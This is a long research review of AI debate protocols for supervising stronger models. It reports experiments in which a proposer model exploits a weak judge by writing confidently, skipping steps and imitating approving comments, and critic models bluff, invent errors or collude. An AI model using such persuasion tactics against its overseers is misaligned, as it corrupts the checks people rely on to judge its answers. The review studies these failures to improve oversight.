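A different protocol gives the second player the job of estimating probabilities instead of attacking a solution. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) as a response to obfuscated arguments, which hide a flaw from an honest opponent. In outline, the game works like this:

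1. The prover makes a claim, such as that a certain answer is correct, and breaks it into simpler subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a person can check the claim directly.

The estimator can doubt a false claim without finding the flaw in it. Suppose a prover divides the claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold, and the estimator cannot tell which one is false. If it gives each a probability of 90% and the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. The prover can gain only by pointing to a subclaim whose probability is wrong, and it has no good way of choosing one if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

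The example also shows why the theory needs stable decompositions, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities do not greatly change the verdict on the main claim. If the estimator gives each subclaim a 95% probability instead of 90%, the chance that all ten are true rises from 35% to 60%. The theory also assumes that an honest prover can break its claim into pieces a person can check, and that the estimator plays a best response, meaning the strategy that does best against the prover's. Under these conditions, an honest prover can expect a positive reward, while a dishonest prover can expect a negative one if the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

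### An attempt to train the prover and the estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for the AAAI Summer Symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on QuALITY questions. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a question about a story was correct. The answer could come from the model or from the list of options, so the prover did not always choose the answer it defended.

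The prover and the estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model, but had separate weights. Two much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the person who checks the final claims. They checked each claim several times, and the majority verdict decided the result.

The estimator trained on these labels by supervised learning. Its loss was the Brier score, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its probability that a subclaim is true and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. The prover trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO), with rewards for exposing subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

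Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's Brier score did not reach some of the worst values seen without training, but it kept fluctuating, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed, so it still behaved much as it had before training. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

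Guan and Hou compare these results with four assumptions of the theory:

| Assumption | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are accurate | Brier score during training | Large fluctuations and no steady improvement |
| Decompositions are stable | Whether subclaims relate to the claim above them | Subclaims drifted off the point |
| The players find best responses | Prover's reward and KL divergence | Reward near zero or negative, and almost no change in behaviour |
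| The final checks are reliable | Agreement between repeated checks | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

The evidence for the second row is the weakest. Guan and Hou print a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model in which the first subclaim does not represent the main claim and the next has little to do with the first. The prover failed to decompose the claim sensibly, but stability in the theory is a more specific property. It concerns how far the verdict moves when the probabilities change, and even relevant subclaims could lack it. In the same transcript, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% at every level, even though it could read the story.

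Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural. They argue that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even if gradient-based training cannot reach that equilibrium. This is possible, but their experiment provides little evidence for it. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so it received 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations. They also list small models, shallow debates and poor supervision of the decompositions as likely reasons for the lack of learning.

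The paper's abstract describes agents that converge on degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator. The flat KL divergence suggests, more simply, that the prover barely learned anything. Wells and colleagues' critic, by contrast, learned a bad strategy and used it to win. Guan and Hou also didn't test the protocol on deliberately hidden flaws or report the trained system's final-answer accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation or improves answers.

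In further work, they plan to start with claims that software can check exactly, which would remove the noise from the rewards. They would then train the estimator until its probabilities were accurate before letting the prover and estimator adapt to each other. If learning still failed, the case for a structural problem would be much stronger.

### A winning strategy that training may not find

Lechner and colleagues provide better support for the general idea that debaters may be unable to learn a winning honest strategy even when one exists. In their mathematical model, the debaters know a set of possible judging rules, but not which one the judge follows. In each round, the proposer answers a new question and the two debaters exchange arguments. They then learn the verdict, but never the correct answer.

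Lechner and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, competing debaters cannot learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. Debaters learn about the judge's rule from a verdict only if they have chosen informative arguments, and an opponent who only wants to win has no reason to do that. The result concerns specially constructed problems, so it does not imply that adversarial training usually fails.

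They also study a judge who sometimes makes errors. For any *d* greater than 1, they construct a problem in which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, every learner makes at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each question after answering it, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. In debate, when *d* is 10, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the proposer wrong about 10% of the time, though the theorem gives only the order of magnitude.

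This is a worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. Wells and colleagues' judge made errors far more often than that, but the proposer still improved. A proposer can improve as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

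## Debate training that kept a weak judge reliable

The judge stayed reliable for longer in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who trained a Gemini model with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, both with and without a critic. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit the judge and gave worse answers.

### The models and the problems

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debating roles. It had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model whose weights stayed fixed. The problems came from a private collection resembling the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training and half for validation. In the debate runs, they used the answer key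 only to measure accuracy.

The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge became the weaker model only during training. Kenton and colleagues wanted to imitate a developer that uses its previous model to supervise training of the next one.

The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. In this baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution with no critique, as in open consultancy. A run using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gave an approximate upper bound.

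### Rewards and training steps

The proposer's reward is *r*, the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. The rewards always add to one, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting 0.5 from each would make it zero-sum without changing which outcomes either player prefers, so both versions have the same equilibria.

Averaging eight votes from the judge makes the reward less noisy. If the judge has a 60% chance of approving a solution, the standard deviation is 0.49 for a single vote and 0.17 for the average of eight. But averaging cannot remove errors that the judge makes every time, which are the ones a model can learn to exploit.

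Rewards depended on penalties as well as votes. The critic lost reward in proportion to how far its visible critique exceeded a word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. Its private reasoning could be any length. A player whose private reasoning did not follow the required format received −1 in place of its whole reward.

Each training step updated the model in both roles, proposer and critic. For each question, the training software picked one turn at random. If it picked the critique, the model wrote one solution and several critiques of it, and the judge voted on each debate. If it picked the solution, the model wrote several solutions, each followed by one critique. Only the responses at the chosen turn entered the update, so about half of each batch trained the proposer and half the critic. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player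 training stable.

### Measuring the judge's reliability

Since accuracy can mislead when most solutions are correct, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. It comes from four counts:

- TP: correct solutions that the judge accepts
- FN: correct solutions that the judge rejects
- FP: wrong solutions that the judge accepts
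- TN: wrong solutions that the judge rejects

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The coefficient is +1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the correct answers, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. According to *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance measures for medical imaging, swapping the two classes doesn't change the coefficient but can change the F1 score.

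Suppose a judge reads 200 solutions, of which 150 are correct. It accepts 135 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The numerator of the MCC is 135 × 35 − 15 × 15 = 4,500 and the denominator is √(150 × 150 × 50 × 50) = 7,500, so the MCC is 0.60. The table compares this judge with two that training has made worse in opposite ways.

| Judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
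| Reliable at first | 135 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 85% | 0.60 |
| Accepts nearly everything | 150 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 77.5% | 0.28 |
| Rejects too many correct solutions | 60 | 90 | 5 | 45 | 52.5% | 0.28 |

The second judge catches only 5 of the 50 wrong solutions, yet its accuracy still looks respectable. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends the coefficient because it is high only when a classifier does well on all four counts in the confusion matrix. The coefficient also suits debate because it falls whichever player exploits the judge, since a persuasive proposer gets more wrong solutions accepted and a persuasive critic gets more correct ones rejected.

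The judge's weights are fixed, so its verdicts can become less reliable only if the model changes what the judge reads. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat a decline in MCC during training as the sign of judge exploitation.

There are two reasons for caution. As the proposer improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder to spot, which would lower the coefficient even if the proposer made no attempt to persuade. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) points out that the coefficient also depends on the share of solutions that are correct. This effect is small here. A judge that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.62 when 65% of solutions are correct and 0.60 when 75% are, which is roughly the range the proposer covered.

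### Accuracy with and without a critic

In the baseline, the judge's MCC declined steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. In debate, the reward rose less, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
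|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only (baseline) | 3 | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Debate | 4 | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| RLVR | 1 | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

Debate recovered 45% of the distance between the baseline and the ceiling:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45

The percentage is much less certain than it looks because it is the ratio of two small differences. It would be 23% if the debate result were at the lower end of its interval, and 66% if the RLVR result were at the lower end of its own. The RLVR result also comes from a single run.

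The estimated probability that debate has the higher peak is 99.87%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is overconfident because it counts repeated answers to the same problem as independent. The four pooled debate runs also span three word limits and include a different critic prompt, although the researchers report similar peaks and training curves across the runs.

They consider the two-point gain less important than the fact that accuracy lasted. Finding when accuracy peaked in a run requires an answer key, and debate is meant for tasks that have none. A developer training against the judge alone would see the reward rising and have no reason to stop, even after the answers began to get worse. Comparing peaks therefore favors the baseline, because it assumes that someone stopped training at the right moment.

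The lower learning rate complicates this argument. Debate runs make smaller updates and use only half of each batch to train the proposer, so they train it less per step than the baseline does. That could delay exploitation even if the critic contributed nothing, and the three baseline runs do not test this because they differed only in their random seed. Slower training is probably not the whole explanation, since the debate runs had time to reach a higher peak and stay near it, and preliminary debates against a frozen critic did no better than the baseline.

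### What the proposer learned without an opponent

The baseline proposer learned to write confidently, skip steps and imitate approving comments from a judge or critic in its solutions. This imitation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One published problem asks in how many orders a secretary could type the letters left after lunch, when each new letter goes on top of the pile. The proposer assumed that the ninth and last letter was always the first one typed after lunch, and answered 128. But that letter could have been typed already or could arrive later in the afternoon. The proposer repeatedly described its solution as clear and correct, and the judge accepted the false assumption.

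Kenton and colleagues tried two other remedies that needed no critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the one it preferred earned the reward. The proposer exploited this judge even faster, because the judge often chose on grounds other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline faster. The baseline is a more credible comparison because two plausible ways of improving it made it worse.

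The study also offers a possible reason why exploitation spreads so easily. The proposer's reward was much higher on training problems than on validation problems with RLVR, but this gap was much smaller with a judge. The difference between the two methods grew when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more problem-specific. If so, a few exploitable questions could teach a model habits that it then uses everywhere.

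### How the debates changed

The debate proposer still took shortcuts late in training and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the baseline's other tactics. The critic conceded often at first and rarely by the end. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower bound for a sum and assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic objected that when the sum equals this bound, a cubic equation that needs three positive roots has only one real root. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic made up an objection to a correct answer about a geometric sequence. The judge checked the calculation and accepted the answer.

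The critic's instructions had little effect on its behavior. One critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, while another had instructions to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both ended up attacking nearly every solution, because they received a reward only when the judge ruled against the proposer.

### Testing whether the players were still learning

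If the proposer and critic improve at the same speed in self-play, each keeps winning about as often as before, so a steady win rate does not show that learning has stopped. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, matching each checkpoint with opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in the training run.

Proposers from later in training won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through, while critics improved against a fixed proposer until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after that. Validation accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through training, so the debaters probably did stop learning.

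The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each player keeps adopting a strategy that beats the opponent's latest one and later returns to one it had dropped. This is mildly reassuring, since the 2018 proposal raised the worry that honest players might forget how to expose lies. However, matches between neighbouring checkpoints would not reveal a slower cycle, and the researchers tested only the version with a 100-word limit.

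### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The standard judge could solve many of the problems itself, so it might not have needed much help. Kenton and colleagues weakened it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. They then compared the baseline, debate with one critique, and debate in which the proposer could answer the critique before the judge voted.

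| Protocol with the weakened judge | Judge's MCC over training | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | Least stable | Lowest |
| Solution and critique | More stable | Higher |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | Most stable | Highest |

Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level of MCC for keeping accuracy high, although a low MCC also slows learning.

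Without a rebuttal, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including false claims about what the proposer had written, and the weakened judge often believed them. A rebuttal lets the proposer point out that such claims are false. In one example, the critic vaguely told the judge to look hard at a derivative in a correct solution. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and explained what it established, and the judge ruled in the proposer's favour. Many rebuttals were less constructive, with the proposer also writing in capital letters and making accusations.

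With prompted debaters, by contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdict. Adding a rebuttal did not help in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with the standard judge either. The extra turn therefore seems useful mainly when the judge cannot check the critic's claims and the critic has learned to exploit this. The extra turn also reduces the share of each batch used to train first solutions from about half to a third, so slower training might explain some of the added stability here too.

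### Players told to deceive

In another experiment, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong final answer and make it convincing. Accuracy was much lower at first, but training raised it to about the same peak as with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues think ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way for the proposer to win.

The proposer learned to disregard the instruction in the baseline as well as in debate, so the judge's reward was enough to override it. Debate again kept the judge reliable afterwards. With the weakened judge, the baseline proposer spent about 20% of training learning to disregard the instruction and then began to exploit the judge.

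The result was less encouraging when the critic was also instructed to deceive by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. With the weakened judge, this critic invented errors throughout training. The judge became less reliable than in ordinary debate, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test. An instruction has no effect once the model stops following it, whereas a goal acquired in earlier training might persist or resurface. In a post about the study, they add that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training while a model is still well-behaved enough to compete.

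### A critic rewarded for the truth

The critic's reward levelled off early, which might mean that it could not detect the remaining mistakes. To test this, the researchers trained critics with the answer key on solutions from a fixed proposer. One critic was rewarded for classifying each solution correctly. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to support correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones.

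The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge rather than in telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was either too noisy to give a clear reward or too unlikely to change its initial verdict, but they tested neither explanation.

The second critic's slow progress fits Elasky and colleagues' condition that the judge must check the critic's claims. It also suggests a limit on what stronger debaters can achieve with a fixed judge, since the critic's extra knowledge helps little if the judge doesn't act on it.

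### Word limits and the balance of the game

The favourable results all depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. With a 150-word limit, the critic still became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held.

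Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. In the post, they trace the imbalance between critic and proposer to the order of play, because the critic can adapt its attack to a particular solution, while the proposer has to write one that will withstand any attack.

A word limit can stop the critic from overwhelming the judge, but a short critique cannot always explain a subtle error, so the best limit probably depends on the task. A hundred words is enough to point to a bad step in a competition problem but may be far too few to explain a flaw in a long research report, which is closer to the work that debate is supposed to supervise.

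In the post, the researchers compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept dishonest critiques because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer. But the proposer and critic share one set of weights, as in Wells and colleagues' experiment, and the researchers did not measure whether bluffing carried over to the model's other behaviour. Separate weights would avoid much of this problem but require twice the memory.

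The question matters because the researchers' main safety argument for debate is based on their fear that a model often rewarded for getting around its user's intentions will come to do so in general. Debate could prevent some of this by exposing the proposer's tricks, but in these runs it also rewarded the same model for using tricks as a critic.

### Limits of the mathematical test

The accuracy figures cover only final answers, and a proposer can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. This also makes judging harder, because even when the critic finds a real flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is right. In the theory of debate, finding one false step is supposed to spare the judge that work.

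Other teams cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because the problems, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the starting model are proprietary. The judge and debaters also come from the same family of models, so the gap in ability between them may differ in kind from the gap between a person and a far more capable system. Mathematics has definite answers that a judge can try to derive, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in tasks that require value judgements. For such tasks, they propose measuring progress with a stronger model that takes no part in training.

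### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the judge came to reject more and more correct solutions. The two experiments differed in many ways at once.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Private, similar to AIME | Harder levels of the public MATH set |
| Debater at the start | Slightly below the judge as a solver | Near the ceiling on MATH, according to Kenton and colleagues |
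| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, also tested in a weakened form | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debater model itself |
| Limit on the visible critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer in the rebuttal runs | Critic |
| Debate runs | Four in the main comparison | One for each set-up |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the second row. Their model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions, so training could reward real progress in either role. A model that has already mastered a task has less to gain from better mathematics, so it may improve mainly in persuasion. This is a conjecture, because neither team varied problem difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

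The word limit has better support, since Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated when they removed it. Wells and colleagues' critic could use several times as many words. The judge's strength probably contributed too. A stronger judge slowed the exploitation in Wells and colleagues' experiment, and weakening the judge made it worse in Kenton and colleagues'. The judge's instructions may also have helped. Kenton and colleagues warned their judge that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, while Wells and colleagues had done little to improve the prompt for their weaker judge.

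None of these differences explains why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated but kept rising when Wells and colleagues' critic did. The first critic may have won so completely that correct and wrong solutions earned almost the same reward, while the second left enough of a difference for the proposer to learn from. Alternatively, even a very noisy reward may have been enough to train Wells and colleagues' proposer to shorten familiar solutions.

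## Whether the critic must be trained too

Self-play debate training trains the proposer and the critic to win against each other. A developer could instead train only the proposer and prompt an existing model, with its weights fixed, to criticise each solution. Kenton and colleagues' main comparison is between a proposer with no critic and a proposer whose critic trained alongside it, so the gain could have come from having a critic or from training it. Separating these effects requires a third condition, in which the proposer trains against a fixed critic.

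A fixed critic has practical advantages. Every update can go towards better solutions, the critic cannot learn to overwhelm the judge, and the model that writes the solutions gets no practice at bluffing as a critic. The main argument against it is that a fixed judge and a fixed critic together give the proposer a fixed source of reward. In their post about the study, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents this. Continuing to train the critic might be enough to prevent it.

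### Nested best-of-N

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment studied the question without any training, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Their method, nested best-of-N, builds a tree of real replies for each question and then sets the strength of the proposer and the critic separately. It works from the last turn back to the first:

1. The debater model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.
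2. The judge reads every complete debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
3. For each critique, best-of-*n* selection favours the rebuttals with the highest scores. The expected score after this selection becomes the critique's value.
4. For each solution, best-of-*m* selection favours the critiques with the lowest values, because the critic wants the judge to say no. The expected result becomes the solution's value.
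5. Best-of-*n* selection among the solutions favours those with the highest values.
6. An answer key supplies the probability that the selected solution is correct, which is the proposer accuracy.

Debates without a rebuttal skip step 3. The exact formula for best-of-*n* applies at every level, so one scored tree gives results for any combination of strengths. Setting *m* to 1 represents a critic that follows its prompt with no further optimisation. The solution's value is then the plain average over its 50 critiques. A larger *m* represents a stronger critic.

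The tree needs about 52,500 calls to the debater model per question. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, these calls cost about $500, and judging with Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, added about $3. Sampling is not always cheaper than training, since the debate runs on MATH problems described earlier cost about $250 each, though with a much smaller debater. Each additional turn multiplies the number of calls, which makes longer debates too expensive.

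The cost is also why the study has only 28 questions. They come from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of the grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used; and miniF2F-Lean, a set of theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of its attempts, so that a better protocol had room to help.

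### When a stronger critic changes the answer

Suppose the model has written one correct solution, C, and one wrong solution, W, with two critiques of each and no rebuttals. The proposer picks the solution with the higher value, which is the mean of the solution's two scores (one for each critique) with an average critic, or the lower score with a worst-case critic.

| Scores for C | Scores for W | Average critic | Worst-case critic | Effect of optimising the critic |
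|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.2 | C wins, 0.55 to 0.45 | C wins, 0.5 to 0.2 | None |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2 | C wins, 0.35 to 0.25 | W wins, 0.2 to 0.1 | Harmful |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.3 | W wins, 0.60 to 0.55 | C wins, 0.5 to 0.3 | Helpful |

In the top row, the stronger critic lowers both values but doesn't change their order. In the middle row, one critique leads the judge to rate the correct solution as almost certainly wrong, and a critic that optimises for the judge's verdict will favour that critique. The two solutions tie at *m* = 2, and the wrong one leads by 0.21 to 0.16 at *m* = 3, so little optimisation is needed to put it ahead. In the bottom row, only one critique exposes the error in W, and averaging weakens its effect.

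A stronger critic therefore helps only if the most damaging critique of a wrong solution does more damage than the most damaging critique of a correct one. Whether it does depends on the judge as much as on the critic.

### What happened when each side got stronger

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone, with no critic, raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the ARC puzzles. But on LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell as the number of candidate solutions increased from one to twenty, even though the judge's approval rose.

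Adding a prompted critic countered this overfitting on LiveCodeBench and Lean. The judge approved fewer of the selected solutions, and more of them were correct. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and the puzzles. On Lean, it lowered accuracy while raising the proposer's win rate, the usual pattern of judge exploitation. The judge could not run the Lean checker, so a confident defence of a broken proof may have been hard for it to reject.

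Extra rounds also add text, which might help on its own. Arcadia Alignment checked this by letting the proposer reason for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and the puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on Lean.

Optimising the critic made no detectable difference in any of the three domains. A best-of-10 critic produced about the same proposer accuracy as an average one, and optimising the rebuttals did not improve accuracy either. The result was similar across three judge models and on 30 randomly drawn questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved. It also held on LiveCodeBench when the judge reasoned before voting.

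Rebuttals helped here, but Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them with prompted debaters, and Arnesen and colleagues found that refutation played a weak role after training. One likely reason for the difference is the critic's instructions. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with a solution, whereas this critic had to attack every solution and could never concede. Such a critic makes many false claims about correct solutions, so there are more errors for a rebuttal to correct.

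### Averaging over many critiques

A comment on the post by Arcadia Alignment reports a follow-up analysis of two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging over them, which gives a steadier estimate of how a solution holds up against the ordinary critic, had a large effect. Searching among them for the harshest had a minimal effect, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

The top row of the table shows why averaging can matter so much. If the judge saw one random critique of each solution, W would win half the time, because its score of 0.7 is higher than both of C's scores. Averaging the scores from both critiques always favours C, even though the critic is no stronger.

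The finding that a prompted critic is enough therefore applies to a prompted critic with 50 attempts at each solution. When Kenton and colleagues trained their proposer, each of its solutions got a single critique. Training averages out some of the noise, since one lucky verdict has little influence across thousands of debates. But the proposer learns more slowly from noisy verdicts, so the value of a fixed critic in training may depend partly on how many critiques the developer can run for each solution.

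### A counterexample with the wrong number

Results varied more between questions than the averages suggest. Optimising the critic raised accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. Arcadia Alignment's explanation is that the critic was just capable enough to find a numerical counterexample (an input on which the program fails) in some of its critiques, and that selection favoured those critiques.

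In one published example, the problem is to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network with *N* arms of length *M*, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula that fits the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length one, calculated an average of 6 moves, and found that the formula also gives 6. The judge scored the solution 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated an average of 4 for the same case and pointed out that the formula gives 6. The judge's score fell to zero.

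The formula is indeed wrong, but so is the number in the winning critique. The first two moves visit one tip and return to the centre. After that, each attempt reaches the other tip with probability one half, and a failed attempt costs two moves. The average number of remaining moves, *x*, satisfies

*x* = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + *x*)

so *x* is 3 and the true average is 5. The stronger critique reached the right conclusion through a wrong calculation, and a judge that answers in one word had no opportunity to check it. A false figure could sink a correct solution in the same way, as in the middle row of the table.

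Optimising the critic did harm on another question, which asked for the cheapest way to buy two kinds of machine. The proposer's program was wrong, but even the best critiques contained no input that breaks it. In one, the critic tried two inputs, admitted that the program handled both correctly, and insisted that some other input would make it fail. If no critique contains a real counterexample, choosing the one the judge finds most damaging mainly selects for tone. This fits Elasky and colleagues' condition that a critic helps only when it can tell right from wrong solutions better than the judge can.

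### Why the null result is inconclusive

Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that training the critic is useless, because its method could easily miss a small benefit. If the proposer chooses between only two solutions, even a perfect critic can raise accuracy only a little. A slightly optimised critic will rarely change the order of the solutions, and although a strongly optimised one could do so more often, the estimates would then depend on a few extreme critiques.

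With a pool of 50 critiques, a best-of-10 critic puts so much weight on the most damaging ones that the estimate is only about as precise as a plain average over nine or ten. The estimate is therefore noisiest at the setting where a real effect would be easiest to see. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help a strongly optimised proposer, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the effect was real.

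The proposer may also have been too weak for a better critic to matter. In most of these experiments accuracy was still rising at the strongest level of selection, so the proposer had not yet begun to exploit the prompted critic, though a few of the accuracy curves had started to bend downwards. An optimised critic might become useful only once the proposer begins to exploit a prompted one, or on harder questions.

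To limit cost, the researchers also switched off Sonnet 4.6's private reasoning, which handicapped the critic because it had to reason in text the judge could read. It often announced several flaws and then rejected them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. Selection can pick the least clumsy of 50 such critiques, but training, or simply allowing private reasoning, could remove the problem.

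A more basic limitation is that best-of-N starts afresh on every question. Arcadia Alignment considers success under best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning. Treating it as necessary is reasonable for the proposer, since a protocol that selects worse solutions at the outset is a poor candidate for training, but it is less convincing for the critic. The case for training the critic is that, over hundreds of updates, the proposer will learn which kinds of error a fixed critic overlooks and produce more of them. Sampling from an unchanged proposer cannot reproduce that process, so a critic that adds nothing against the starting model could still be necessary later in training.

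### Frozen critics in the Gemini experiments

Kenton and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. In preliminary runs, they trained proposers against frozen critics. They report that debates with frozen critics, or with draws allowed, performed "similar or worse" than the baseline without a critic.

This evidence comes from real training, but the paper reports it in one sentence, without accuracy figures, learning curves or the number of runs. It also doesn't specify the frozen critic's model, instructions or word limit. The sentence combines two changes to the protocol, so a reader cannot tell which did worse than the baseline and which only matched it.

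The two teams disagree about more than the value of training. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic helped considerably, while Kenton and colleagues found that it didn't help at all. Several differences could explain this:

- **Length of optimisation.** The Gemini proposer had a whole training run in which to learn the frozen critic's habits. Best-of-20 selection is much weaker.
- **Willingness to attack.** The critic in the main Gemini runs conceded often at first, and training made it stop. If the frozen critic had similar instructions, it would have gone on conceding.
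- **Strength of the judge.** The Gemini judge could reason at length and solve two-thirds of the problems alone. A judge that answers in one word has more to gain from any critic.
- **Number of critiques.** The sampling study averaged over 50 critiques for each solution, and the Gemini proposer's solutions received one each.

Only the first of these supports the claim that a critic must keep learning. The second would call for a better prompt, the third for a judge that needs the help, and the fourth for more critiques per solution. The runs therefore don't justify the word "essential", although the result is evidence against assuming that any prompted critic is good enough.

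Kenton and colleagues' matches between checkpoints further complicate their claim, because the critic stopped improving early in training, yet the judge stayed reliable well beyond that point. One explanation is that the proposer needed a good critic but not one that kept changing. In that case, a developer could train the critic for a while and then freeze it. But the critic kept receiving updates, and it may have been adapting its attacks to the proposer without becoming stronger overall. Matches between neighbouring checkpoints cannot distinguish these explanations.

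### A fixed critic that the writer learned to evade

*RLAC* (2025) reports fuller figures for a fixed critic, in a game that resembles debate but has no judge. A generator model writes a text or a program, and a critic names a single likely fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external validator checks the claim. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Both models train with repeated rounds of DPO.

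In one test, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator checked facts against Wikipedia. The researchers compared the full method with a version whose critic was never trained and a version whose validator gave random answers.

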